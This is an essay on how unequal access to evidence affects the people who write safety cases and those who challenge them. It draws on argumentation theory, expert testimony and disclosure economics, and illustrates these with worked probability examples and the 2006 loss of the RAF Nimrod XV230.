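# Information and power asymmetry between those who make safety cases and those who challenge them

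## Safety cases, their challengers and the conditions for a fair argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operating context. The party that wants to run or sell the system usually writes it. This may be the operator of a nuclear plant, the maker of an aircraft or a company about to release an AI model. Someone else then examines the case, such as a government inspectorate, an assessor employed by the operator, an outside laboratory or, after an accident, a lawyer for the injured. The proponent is the party that puts the case forward, and a challenger is anyone whose task is to test it.

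The proponent of a safety case usually has more information and power than the challenger. The proponent designed the system, ran the tests and keeps the results, and it often decides how much of this the challenger sees. It therefore influences which objections anyone can raise, whether or not its argument is good. Argumentation theorists have long asked what a fair exchange between two parties requires. They developed their answer without reference to reactors or software, but it fits safety cases fairly well, with one large gap.

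A small invented example shows the parts. A warehouse firm wants to run a robot arm in an area that its staff also cross. The firm's claim is that the arm stops before it can strike anyone who steps in. As evidence the firm offers 2,000 trials in which a person walked into the area, and in every one of them the arm stopped. An inspector reads this and has three questions:

- Are 2,000 trials enough? An arm that misses one stop in 667 still has about a 5% chance of getting through 2,000 independent trials without a miss, since (1 − 1/667)^2000 is roughly 0.05. If staff cross the area 5,000 times a year, such an arm would fail to stop seven or eight times a year.
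- Were the trials like a working day? People crouch, or carry boxes that hide their legs, and a scanner that picks out one upright adult may miss them.
- Are these all the trials? An earlier series with a dozen misses would change what the clean series is worth.

These are critical questions, which a challenger may put to an argument and the proponent must answer for the argument to stand. Which questions apply depends on the kind of argument. The step from trials to working days, for instance, is an argument from analogy, so the challenger can ask whether the trials were like working days in the respects that matter.

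An inspector can raise all three points without claiming that the arm is dangerous, but each point requires something different. The inspector needs only a calculator to press the point about numbers. The point about crouching occurs mainly to people who know how scanners fail, and the inspector can't pursue the point about missing trials without the firm's test log.

### The critical discussion

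Pragma-dialectics is the theory of argumentation that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed at the University of Amsterdam from the 1970s onwards. It treats arguing as something people do with words ("pragma", from pragmatics, the study of language in use) in an exchange between someone who holds a view and someone who doubts it ("dialectics"). Its central concept is the critical discussion, which *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model* (Blair, 2006) describes as an ideal model in which two parties with a difference of opinion agree to use arguments and follow a rational procedure to try to resolve it. The protagonist defends the standpoint and the antagonist doubts it. In a safety case, these roles correspond to the proponent and the challenger.

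Gascón's *Brothers in arms* sets out the model's four stages. In the confrontation stage, one party makes clear that it does not accept the other's standpoint. Here, the inspector is not convinced that the arm stops in time. In the opening stage, the parties agree on who defends the standpoint and who doubts it, what both take as given and which rules they will follow. The firm and the inspector might agree on a normal walking speed, for example. In the argumentation stage, the firm gives reasons, the inspector responds critically and the firm answers with further reasons. In the concluding stage, the parties establish the result. The difference counts as resolved only if both agree either that the standpoint is acceptable or that its defender must retract it.

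Van Eemeren and Grootendorst wrote several versions of the rules, including a short code of ten prohibitions for practical use. Three of these matter most in a dispute over safety. Neither party may stop the other from putting forward a standpoint or casting doubt on one. A party who puts forward a standpoint may not refuse to defend it when the other asks. A party whose defence has failed may not maintain the standpoint, and a doubter who has heard a conclusive defence may not continue to doubt.

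The burden of proof therefore lies on one side, because whoever asserts must defend, as Blair puts it, and someone who only questions has asserted nothing. Hitchcock (2003), reviewing *Advances in Pragma-Dialectics*, takes an example from a chapter by the philosopher Erik Krabbe in which a protagonist answers "why?" with "why not?" The reply is fallacious and derails the discussion, because the antagonist never committed himself to the opposite view. A firm that tells the inspector to prove the arm unsafe is making the same move. If the inspector does assert that the scanner misses crouching people, the dispute becomes what pragma-dialecticians call mixed, and each side then has a claim to defend.

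Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also distinguish resolving a difference of opinion from settling it. A vote or a coin toss settles a dispute regardless of the merits of the arguments. A licensing decision is also a settlement, because an authority eventually signs or declines to sign, whether or not everyone is convinced. Safety regulators shouldn't be criticised for having a procedure that ends in a decision, but it matters how far the differences were resolved beforehand.

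### What has to hold before the rules can work

In *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (2004), in a passage that Gascón quotes, van Eemeren and Grootendorst say that following the rules is necessary for resolving a difference of opinion but does not guarantee it. They regard the rules as first-order conditions that presuppose higher-order conditions, which they had described with Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs in *Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (1993).

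Second-order conditions concern the participants. *Subjectivity and Governance in Procedural Theories of Argument* (Hicks, 1997) collects them from the 1993 book. Participants must be willing to state their opinions, listen, and change their minds when their views do not survive criticism. They should be disinterested in the outcome, meaning that they will risk having to give up a belief they cannot defend. They must also be able to reason validly, keep several lines of argument in view and weigh competing considerations.

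Third-order conditions require circumstances in which participants can use the rights their roles give them. Taboo subjects, unequal time or one party's authority over the other can prevent this. Hitchcock reports Jackson's example of the classroom, where the teacher's authority, the students' fear of losing face and the shortage of time all discourage disagreement.

Good intentions do not guarantee the right attitude. Gascón cites an experiment in which people judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted 71% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of the valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Judging syllogisms in a laboratory is very different from reading test results as an engineer, so the exact figures mean little here, but the direction of the error is worrying. A reviewer who already thinks a system is safe is liable to accept weak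 arguments for its safety, even in good faith.

The 1993 list covers abilities to reason, but a challenger of a safety case also needs knowledge of the subject. Hitchcock describes a precedent for counting that knowledge among the conditions, a study by Dale Brashers, Stephen Haas and Judith Neidig of what adults with HIV or AIDS would say to a doctor who was reluctant to prescribe an experimental drug. The researchers treat the patient's lack of expertise, real or perceived, as a missing higher-order condition, along with the shortage of time and the patient's own stake in the outcome. By Hitchcock's count, only three of the eleven strategies that patients reported addressed such deficits: showing that they knew the subject, appealing to the collaborative nature of the relationship and drawing out the doctor's counter-arguments. Several others were bargaining, such as threatening to find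 another doctor.

Hicks objects that the whole scheme stipulates a mature and critical arguer without explaining where such a person comes from. He thinks the capacity for critical discussion is a social achievement that takes a good deal of discipline and governance to produce. The same seems true of institutions. An inspectorate that can follow a reactor designer's reasoning (an "intelligent customer", in the nuclear industry's phrase) exists because somebody recruited, trained and paid its staff.

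For disputes over safety cases the conditions come down to four headings:

- Attitudes: will the proponent give up its claim if the claim fails, and is the challenger ready both to doubt and to be convinced? A firm with money at stake is never disinterested, so the practical test is what it does when a result goes against it.
- Competence: does the challenger understand the system well enough to think of the right questions and to judge the answers?
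- Access: can the challenger obtain the evidence that bears on its questions, including evidence that the proponent left out of the case?
- Freedom from pressure: can the challenger ask, persist and report a bad result without putting its job, contract or budget at risk, and does it have the time to do so?

Attitudes and competence come from the second-order conditions, and freedom from pressure is adapted from the third-order ones. The condition that neither party has authority over the other, taken literally, fits safety regulation badly. An inspectorate that can refuse a licence has authority over the applicant, and few people would want it to give up that power. Authority does harm when someone uses it to shut off doubt, but the power to demand an answer makes doubts harder to ignore. The heading therefore covers pressure on those who doubt, whether it comes from the proponent, a ministry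 or the challenger's own management. This includes pressure on the proponent's engineers, who may know the weak points better than anyone outside.

### Access as an addition to the theory

The accounts of the higher-order conditions by Gascón, Hicks and Hitchcock cover motives, abilities, authority, time and face, but not access, meaning whether a party can get facts that the other party holds. The closest they come is Gascón's quotation from van Eemeren and Grootendorst (1988) that a good discussant is against "monopolies of knowledge". But van Eemeren and Grootendorst were describing an attitude, the anti-dogmatism of a member of Karl Popper's open society, and an inspector can fully have that attitude and still be unable to see the test log. Access is therefore an extension of the theory and has to be argued for.

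Part of the argument comes from the theory's own procedures, under which the parties need some way to check factual premises. *Pragma-Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation* (Lumer, 2010) notes that van Eemeren and Grootendorst mention common observation and, in the 2004 book, sources such as encyclopedias and other reference works. Either party can consult reference works, but they don't record how often a particular robot arm failed to stop last March. If only the firm has that record, the inspector can express doubt about the premise but cannot check it until the firm hands the record over.

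Lumer also faults the two authors for paying too little attention to differences in what people know. Where the difference is large, he says, one speaker may be justified in believing something that the other is not, and they can then agree at most that the other speaker cannot check some of the premises. An inspector cannot leave the argument there, because she has to decide whether the arm may run. Without access, she has to take the firm's word, which raises the separate problem of how the firm chose what to show.

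The purpose of a safety review provides a further reason. Blair contrasts the critical discussion with the epistemic investigation, which starts from an open question instead of a disagreement and requires investigators to gather evidence for and against each answer before they assess and revise it. A review of a safety case has elements of both. The inspector doubts another party's standpoint, as in a critical discussion, but must also find out whether it is true, because whether the arm hits people does not depend on what the two sides agree. Blair concludes that the inner workings of an investigation can be modelled as a series of critical discussions. A review can therefore combine the two, but only if somebody can collect the evidence.

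Lack of access should be treated separately from lack of competence because the remedies differ, even though either one leaves a reviewer unable to judge a safety case. A reviewer who is missing a log needs the log, whereas one who has the complete log but cannot read it needs training.

### Breaking a rule and lacking a condition

Suppose an earlier series of trials had a dozen misses, and the firm leaves that series out of the safety case. The inspector has no reason to suspect it exists, so never asks about it. Has anyone broken a rule of critical discussion?

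The inspector has not broken any rule, because the rules protect doubt but do not require anyone to think of every worthwhile doubt. The firm's conduct is more questionable, but it is hard to name a rule that it broke. It had a duty to defend its standpoint only once someone asked, and no one did. It did not forbid any question. Gascón explains that van Eemeren and Grootendorst apply their rules primarily to speech acts, and leaving a folder in a drawer is not obviously a speech act. Their general principle of communication excludes insincere contributions, but a firm does not violate it if it honestly considers the old trials irrelevant because it has since adjusted the scanner.

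The firm might instead answer the inspector's question by saying that it is not at liberty to discuss the matter. Leah Polcar, in a chapter that Hitchcock reviews, counts such a reply as a breach of the duty to defend when it withholds support for a standpoint that the speaker has already taken. This breach is so obvious that the other side can easily have it corrected. The missing condition is harder to notice, because the minutes of the meeting may still show pertinent questions, full answers and agreement all round.

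Dale Hample, another contributor to the same volume, adapted the theory to account for this, using the trials of the Inquisition as an extreme case. Pragma-dialecticians use the term "disagreement space" for all the commitments of the other party that one could in principle challenge. The trials presupposed guilt and aimed at a confession, so the accused and their attorneys could not contest guilt. Hample therefore added a "possible disagreement space" between what is arguable in theory and what people actually dispute, consisting of whatever institutions and power leave open to challenge. Undisclosed records also narrow that space, but challengers may not know what has been withheld, whereas the accused knew what they were not allowed to say.

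Whether a rule was broken or a condition was missing affects who is to blame and what would fix the problem. It would be unfair to blame the inspector for not raising trials that only the firm knew about, but it may be fair to blame whoever set up the review without giving the inspector a right to see the log. A broken rule calls for an answer or a retraction. Better arguing in the meeting can't supply a missing condition, which calls for different arrangements.

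### An ideal that nobody meets

An obvious complaint is that real discussions never satisfy these conditions. Hitchcock, following Jackson, says that they are rarely met in practice and calls the Inquisition only an extreme example of a ubiquitous problem. If every safety review falls short, we learn nothing about a particular review by finding that it does.

Pragma-dialecticians reply that the model is a standard against which to compare actual discussions and see where they fail, not a description of them. Jackson goes further and uses the conditions to redesign a practice, by comparing it with the ideal, altering the features that can be altered and observing what happens. Of the three computer-based classroom systems that she describes, the designs that allowed more disagreement and evened out authority helped learning most. But in a system named Virtual Peer, students who had answered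 a physics problem then saw an argument for a different answer, and they were as likely to switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right. More disagreement does not by itself bring people nearer the truth, so adding another reviewer may not be enough to fix a safety review.

*Argumentation in Suboptimal Settings* (2022) argues that when the conditions for a fair argument fail, the ordinary rules neither lapse entirely nor apply unchanged. It proposes dividing the exchange into a preparation stage, where the parties restore the setting or compensate for its defects, and a resolution stage, where the ordinary rules hold. A move that would be a fallacy in the resolution stage can be reasonable in the preparation stage. This helps explain why a court can reasonably order a party to produce documents on pain of a fine. The threat would be a fallacy if it were offered as an argument, but it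 is a reasonable way to obtain the test log so that the argument can start.

*Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* applies the theory of the second best, from welfare economics, to argument. According to this theory, when circumstances are not ideal, moving closer to the ideal may make things worse. For example, readiness to be convinced is a virtue in a critical discussion but a weakness in a safety reviewer who sees only what the proponent selects. Stubborn, somewhat unfair suspicion would probably serve the public better in that case. The four headings therefore do not add up to a score, because a gain under one can be useless or even harmful when nothing has been achieved under another.

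Other critics object to the goal of agreement itself. Gascón cites an example from Harvey Siegel and John Biro in which two racists who share a premise about black candidates follow the rules and agree on how one of them should vote, but their conclusion is still unjustified. Lumer makes the general objection that if the parties can stipulate any premises and rules of inference they like in the opening stage, their consensus will contain too many false and unjustified beliefs.

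Pragma-dialecticians answer that they study how to resolve differences reasonably, and that assessing premises is a task for other disciplines. Van Eemeren adds that long before two particular people meet, their communities have settled much of what they agree on at the outset. Gascón thinks these are good answers to the worry about starting points, but finds that the theory leaves individual discussants too free to choose the rules themselves.

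A fair argument can still reach a false conclusion about safety. If a firm and an inspector share a mistaken figure for walking speed, they can complete all four stages of the argument without a fault and agree, and the robot arm can still hit somebody. Engineers could have caught the mistake, but only with data. Agreement between proponent and challenger is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the challenger could have discovered a false premise. An inspector's signature is much stronger evidence if the inspector read the full test log than if they read only the firm's summary.

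## What can be inferred when the developer chooses the evidence

An inspector who reads only the firm's summary has to take part of it on trust. She can still ask how far to believe the people who wrote it and what a firm in their position would have left out. Philosophers have studied the first question, and economists the second.

### Taking the developer's word

People are epistemically dependent when they must take someone else's word for a claim because they cannot check the evidence themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes them as having good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe the claim. He considers such belief rational, since nobody could check more than a fraction of what they believe. But the dependent person's reasons concern the expert and not the claim, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when one more person hears that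 the expert has evidence for it. A chain of such beliefs can include many people, but it is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence.

For a safety case, that someone usually works for the developer. The chain may be long even inside the company. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. A chief engineer who signs the safety case for a large system is probably in a similar position.

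Hardwig argues that laypeople may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether an objection is good, so a rational layperson must let the expert decide. In a safety review, that would let the proponent judge objections to its own safety case. But his argument assumes that the layperson lacks the competence to do the inquiry and may be unable even to understand its results. A trained inspector who lacks only access to the test log doesn't have this reason to defer to the firm's engineers about her objections.

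Hardwig also lets laypeople refuse to defer to an expert if they have grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He says such personal objections matter less among peers, because peers can test each other's arguments. So the less a challenger can check, the more she has to ask about motives. She could consult a second expert about the first, but Hardwig points out that this only extends and refines her reliance on experts. If everyone who knows the system works for its maker, the second expert will also be the maker's employee.

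### Judging experts who all work for the maker

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust and lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by other experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. As *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains, this means judging the people who testify instead of assessing the issue oneself, which a novice is poorly placed to do. A competent challenger with full access can assess the issue, but one without access needs Goldman's list, and less of it is usable when all the experts are on one side.

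When the developer chooses the evidence, a novice loses the most in judging experts by their arguments. Goldman suggests that a novice who cannot tell whether technical premises are true may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other never manages a reply. He takes this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. Without an opposing expert, the novice cannot make this comparison. The firm's engineers may answer every question fluently, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses do so too.

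Agreement is worth less than it looks. Suppose that one expert, X, believes a hypothesis H, and another, Y, agrees. Goldman shows with Bayes' theorem that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

A blind follower's agreement with a guru is no evidence that the guru is right, because he would agree either way. The same is true of anyone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time when the guru is right and 80% of the time when the guru is wrong. So when ten engineers sign a safety case after reading the same test summary, the later signatures add nothing to the first. An engineer who repeats the test or looks for flaws the first signer never considered does add evidence, because either check could have caught a mistake.

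Engineers' credentials mostly come from outside the firm, so they remain useful evidence even when the developer chooses what to present. A challenger can infer from them that the engineers know how to test this kind of system, but not whether the safety case includes all the tests they ran.

Interests are often the easiest to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may also have picked more promising drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Goldman would use such evidence to prefer a disinterested expert to an interested one, but a challenger can't do this when all the experts have the same employer. She knows that she should discount what they tell her, but not by how much or on which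 points.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Few people can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse in advance, but anyone can see on the day whether it was right. A developer whose earlier systems have run in public for years has a similar record. There is little record to check for a new system or for failures that happen once in a decade, and near misses may appear only in the developer's own files.

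A challenger can learn something about the engineers' ability and motives, but very little about what they left out. To estimate what is missing, she has to consider how the developer selected its evidence.

### One pass out of how many?

Suppose a challenger puts the chance that a system is unsafe at 20%. The developer runs a test once and reports a pass. The test fails an unsafe system 60% of the time and never fails a safe one. Among 1,000 such systems, all 800 safe ones pass, and so do 80 of the 200 unsafe ones. A reported pass therefore lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to 80 in 880, or about 9%.

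Now suppose the developer runs the test three times, independently, and reports one pass. An unsafe system fails all three runs with probability 0.6³, or about 22%, so roughly 157 of the 200 unsafe systems pass at least once. The chance that the system is unsafe is now 157 in 957, or about 16%. The report may be identical to one from a developer who ran the test once, and both are true. A challenger who assumes the test was run only once will put the chance at 9% when it should be 16%. With ten runs, almost every unsafe system would pass at least once and the chance would be 19.9%, so a report of one pass would be nearly worthless. If the developer reported three passes out of three runs, the chance would fall to 1.6%.

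The 16% figure is based on the assumption that the developer would report a single pass whatever the other runs showed, perhaps because the form has room for only one result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models the general case, in which a seller has N results and the buyer can take in only k of them. The seller reports the k best, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. A reviewer with a week to read a long safety case is in a similar position to this buyer, even if the developer has formally withheld nothing.

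A single reported pass looks far worse if the developer could have reported all three results. The developer would have reported any other passes, so a challenger who knows about the other two runs should conclude that both failed.

### Why silence should count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the reasoning with boxes of apples. A box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many and may say as much or as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to a guarantee. If he says there are at least six, buyers should conclude there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

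Economists call this unravelling. Suppose buyers paid an average price for unlabelled boxes. The seller of a full box would earn more by labelling it. Buyers would then know that an unlabelled box held at most 99 apples, so the seller of a box of 99 would have a reason to label it too, and so on down to the empty box.

Milgrom proves the result for what he calls persuasion games, in which an interested party selects verifiable data to influence a decision-maker. He mentions a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. In his proof, the seller can always reveal everything, so in equilibrium his report never leaves the buyer with a lower estimate of quality than the full data would. A buyer who understands the seller's strategy also makes estimates that are right on average. Estimates that are right on average and never too low can't be too high either, so whatever the seller reports,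 the buyer ends up with the estimate that the full data would have given.

In the worked example, suppose everyone knows the developer ran the test once. The developer would have reported a pass, so silence means the system failed. Only unsafe systems fail, so silence raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 20% to 100%. If the test also failed 10% of safe systems, the developers of 120 unsafe and 80 safe systems in every 1,000 would stay silent. Silence would still reveal a failure, but the chance that the system is unsafe would then be 60%.

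Grossman asked what laws that compel disclosure add to laws against lying. He assumed that disclosure costs almost nothing and is easy to verify, and that buyers know the seller has the information. On those assumptions, the disclosure laws seem to add little, because even a monopolist does best by telling everything. Applied to safety, this would make an inspector's right to see the test log almost unnecessary, since she could treat every gap as a failure. But the assumptions are demanding. Milgrom says that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and an inspector who could do that would already have most of what she needs.

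### When the test may never have happened

Milgrom suggested studying the case where nobody can verify how many results a seller has, but did not explore it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings, such as a forecast of annual earnings. In the theory that became the standard exception to unravelling, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

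Suppose each developer runs the test with probability one half, regardless of whether its system is safe, and outsiders cannot tell which developers ran it. Half of the 800 safe systems go untested, so 400 of their developers are silent. Of the 200 unsafe systems, 100 go untested and another 60 fail, so 160 of their developers are silent. The chance that a silent developer's system is unsafe is therefore 160 in 560, or about 29%. If a developer hides a failed test, outsiders will put the probability that its system is unsafe at 29%, instead of the 100% they would assign if it disclosed the failure.

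Even a small doubt about whether the test took place gives a good deal of cover:

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Chance that the system is unsafe, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 75% | 41% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 99% | 94% |
| 100% | 100% |

How much this matters depends on who has to prove what. A regulator who licenses only systems that are less than 10% likely to be unsafe will refuse at 29% just as she would at 100%, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent. But after an accident, an injured person has to show that the system was more likely than not unsafe, and at 29% the claimant loses. Silence alone would raise the figure above 50% only if the claimant could show that the developer was more than 83% likely to have run the test, and the best evidence of that is probably in the developer's files.

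The same arithmetic explains when an adverse inference is sound, which is the courts' term for treating a party's failure to produce evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt its case. The inference is strong when the evidence almost certainly existed and the party could easily have produced it, and it weakens quickly as either becomes doubtful.

In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) study markets in which investors have private information, and find that the manager still discloses news under uncertainty, but only if it is sufficiently favourable. They also find that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to common intuition. Whether published accident reports would have that effect on the developers of risky systems is an open question, since share prices and safety decisions respond to news differently.

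### Sceptical judges and rival parties

Unravelling also requires someone to draw the inference and act on it. Milgrom notes another equilibrium of his sales game, in which the buyer ignores the seller's reports and the seller reports nothing useful. He sets it aside because no sensible buyer would ignore precise information. But a public authority might come close to doing so if its officials approve every application that contains the required documents. Developers would then have no reason to reveal more than is required.

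Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, test the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences. Such a decision-maker knows what to ask for and how to interpret missing information. If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough to bring out all the information, though it can help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

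Parties whose interests oppose the developer's help expose omissions mainly when they can get at the evidence or produce some of their own. An injured claimant or a rival manufacturer would gladly publish a failed test, but neither can disclose a log that only the developer has. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party may reveal less because others are also revealing, and adding parties can leave the decision-maker worse off. This could happen if two outside laboratories each expected the other to pay for an expensive test.

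### Registers, records and presumptions

Registers, record-keeping duties and presumptions are all remedies for a developer's silence, but each makes a different assumption of the unravelling result hold. None helps much if the other assumptions fail badly.

A register of all tests satisfies the assumption that outsiders know the evidence exists. In the worked example, it moves the challenger from the 50% row of the table to the 100% row without requiring the developer to publish any results. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* gives some support for this from a model of company sales. The more likely investors are to know whether a firm has received information, the lower the firm's threshold for disclosing it. The developer must enter each test before seeing the result, because otherwise it could register only the passes. Defining a test is also hard, because a software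 developer may run a system thousands of times while building it. A register that excludes informal runs encourages the developer to try the official test informally first.

A duty to keep records makes it safer to assume that the developer can produce evidence that others can check. A register may show that a test took place in March, but a developer that has since deleted the log can truthfully say that it has nothing to show. If the developer had a duty to keep the log, giving that answer would mean admitting a breach. The duty also protects an honest developer, who can use the log to prove years later that a test went well.

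A presumption is a rule that treats a fact as established until the other side disproves it. It requires a judge or official to draw the inference from silence even if they would not otherwise have done so, which removes the need to assume that they would. Legislators can write presumptions into law, as the European Union has for defective products.

Used alone, a presumption that silent developers have unsafe systems can often be wrong. If there is a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, 400 of every 560 silent developers have safe systems, so a rule that treated all 560 systems as unsafe would be wrong five times out of seven. The rule may still be worth having, because the developer of a safe system can rebut it by running the test and reporting the pass. That defence works if the test is cheap and still possible. The rule is unfair to a developer who would have to recreate a system's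 pre-accident state, unless the law had already required the developer to keep a record of it.

If only one of these were available, a register would probably serve a competent regulator best, because she can draw her own conclusions once she knows what evidence exists. A court with no technical staff may gain more from a presumption.

### Tests that nobody runs

A register has no entry for a test that was never run, and it can even discourage testing. Suppose that a regulator approves systems at the initial 20%. A developer that runs no test keeps its approval, while one that tests has a 12% chance (60% of 20%) of a failure that it can no longer hide. If the regulator instead demands a figure below 10%, an untested system stays off the market, and a developer that runs a single test has an 88% chance of approval. Here the burden of proof gives the developer a reason to test, and the register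 only stops it from hiding the results. For systems already in use, the challenger has to prove that they are unsafe, so the law would need to require developers to test them.

A developer's refusal to test its system is only weak evidence that the system is unsafe. Even if every developer with an unsafe system knew it was unsafe and avoided the test, while half of the developers with safe systems ran it, a refusal would raise the probability that a system was unsafe only from 20% to 33%.

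### Good reasons for silence

Developers sometimes have honest reasons to withhold a result. A report on how testers tried to break into a system can help attackers even if every attempt failed. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye considers information whose release would reduce a firm's future cash flows, such as a trade secret, and uses it to explain why firms disclose selectively.

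Suppose that everyone knows the developer ran the test, but that it would have had an honest reason to withhold one pass in ten, whether or not the system was safe. Then 80 developers of safe systems and 128 developers of unsafe ones stay silent, so a silent developer's system has a 62% chance of being unsafe. This is the same figure as when there is a 10% chance that the test never took place, and the two figures are always equal when the share of passes withheld equals the chance that the test was never run. To an outsider, a pass that the developer keeps secret looks just like a test that it never ran. A broad right to withhold results for security reasons can therefore undo much of what a register achieves, even if most developers use the right honestly. Readers face the same problem when a company removes passages from an outside evaluator's report, because they can't tell whether the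 company removed details that were dangerous or merely embarrassing.

Often only the method needs to stay secret, so the developer can publish the result without it. If the result is sensitive too, the developer can show it to an inspector who is bound to confidentiality. Secrecy is then no longer an honest reason to withhold a result from her, so she can again treat a missing result as a failure. The public still has to take her word for what she saw, which adds a link to Hardwig's chain, but she has seen the evidence and does not work for the developer.

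## The Nimrod safety case and its independent assessor

Access to the evidence helps a reviewer only if they read it. The independent adviser on the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod was QinetiQ, a defence research company separate from the manufacturer. QinetiQ signed off the manufacturer's work without reading any of its reports. About two years later, a hazard the manufacturer had listed destroyed one of the aircraft.

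On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker in mid-air during a surveillance mission over Afghanistan, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Eleven minutes later, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and declared an emergency, but the last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning. The pilot of a Harrier jet above them then reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died.

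An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to examine how the Ministry of Defence had assured itself that the aircraft was airworthy. In the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he traces the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added a cooling pack with its own hot duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

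The cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. It ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay that had no automatic fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

### Three organisations and no doubter

Regulations required a safety case for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The safety case concluded that the aircraft was safe.

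BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that had designed the aircraft, carried out the first two phases of the safety case and was therefore a proponent. Its customer, the ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, managed support for the fleet and carried out the third phase. The team had to challenge BAE Systems' work, but it was also a proponent because it finished the case for an aircraft that its own ministry was flying. QinetiQ was the only party responsible for neither the design nor the fleet.

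Yet QinetiQ never clarified its role, according to the executive summary, and the project team never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case. In the terms of a critical discussion, the parties never completed the opening stage, and none of the three organisations that worked on the Nimrod's safety case over four years took on the role of challenging it.

### The handover meetings of 2004

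BAE Systems handed over its phases in 2004 with much of the analysis unfinished. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified". Some were both, including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many of the unresolved hazards, BAE Systems had made only a vague recommendation for further work.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems gave the customer's project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task properly, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

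QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting. Haddon-Cave writes in the executive summary that QinetiQ's representatives asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. They did not check whether BAE Systems had categorised the risks appropriately, or whether its reports contained evidence that the risks had been reduced. QinetiQ then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations and standards. The project team did not read the reports carefully either. It later classed H73, one of the outstanding hazards, as "Tolerable".

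Air Commodore George Baber, who led the project team, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if the participants had known what they learned later. The BBC's report of his evidence, reposted on a pilots' forum in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, dates the meeting that categorised the hazards to August 2004. But the participants' lack of later knowledge explains only part of the mistake, because H73 was already on the list and they could have known that nobody had assessed it properly.

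The project team could cite QinetiQ's signature, and QinetiQ had relied on what BAE Systems presented. But BAE Systems had not properly assessed H73, the hazard that mattered most, so nobody in Hardwig's chain of trust had the evidence on it. By Goldman's test, QinetiQ's agreement also added no evidence that the safety case was sound, because a company that signs without reading is as likely to sign a bad case as a good one.

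### Questions that needed no new documents

Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". An obvious question was how many hazards were still open and which of them could destroy the aircraft. BAE Systems' reports very probably contained the answer, because there would be little point in blaming people for not reading them carefully if doing so would have revealed nothing.

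Someone could also have asked what would stop a fire in the bay. Haddon-Cave pointed out in 2017 that the safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression there, even though fuel and very hot pipes lay close together. Anyone who had the drawings or spent an hour beside an aircraft could have seen the problem. Army Technology reported that Baber himself called the arrangement a "fundamental design flaw" at the inquest.

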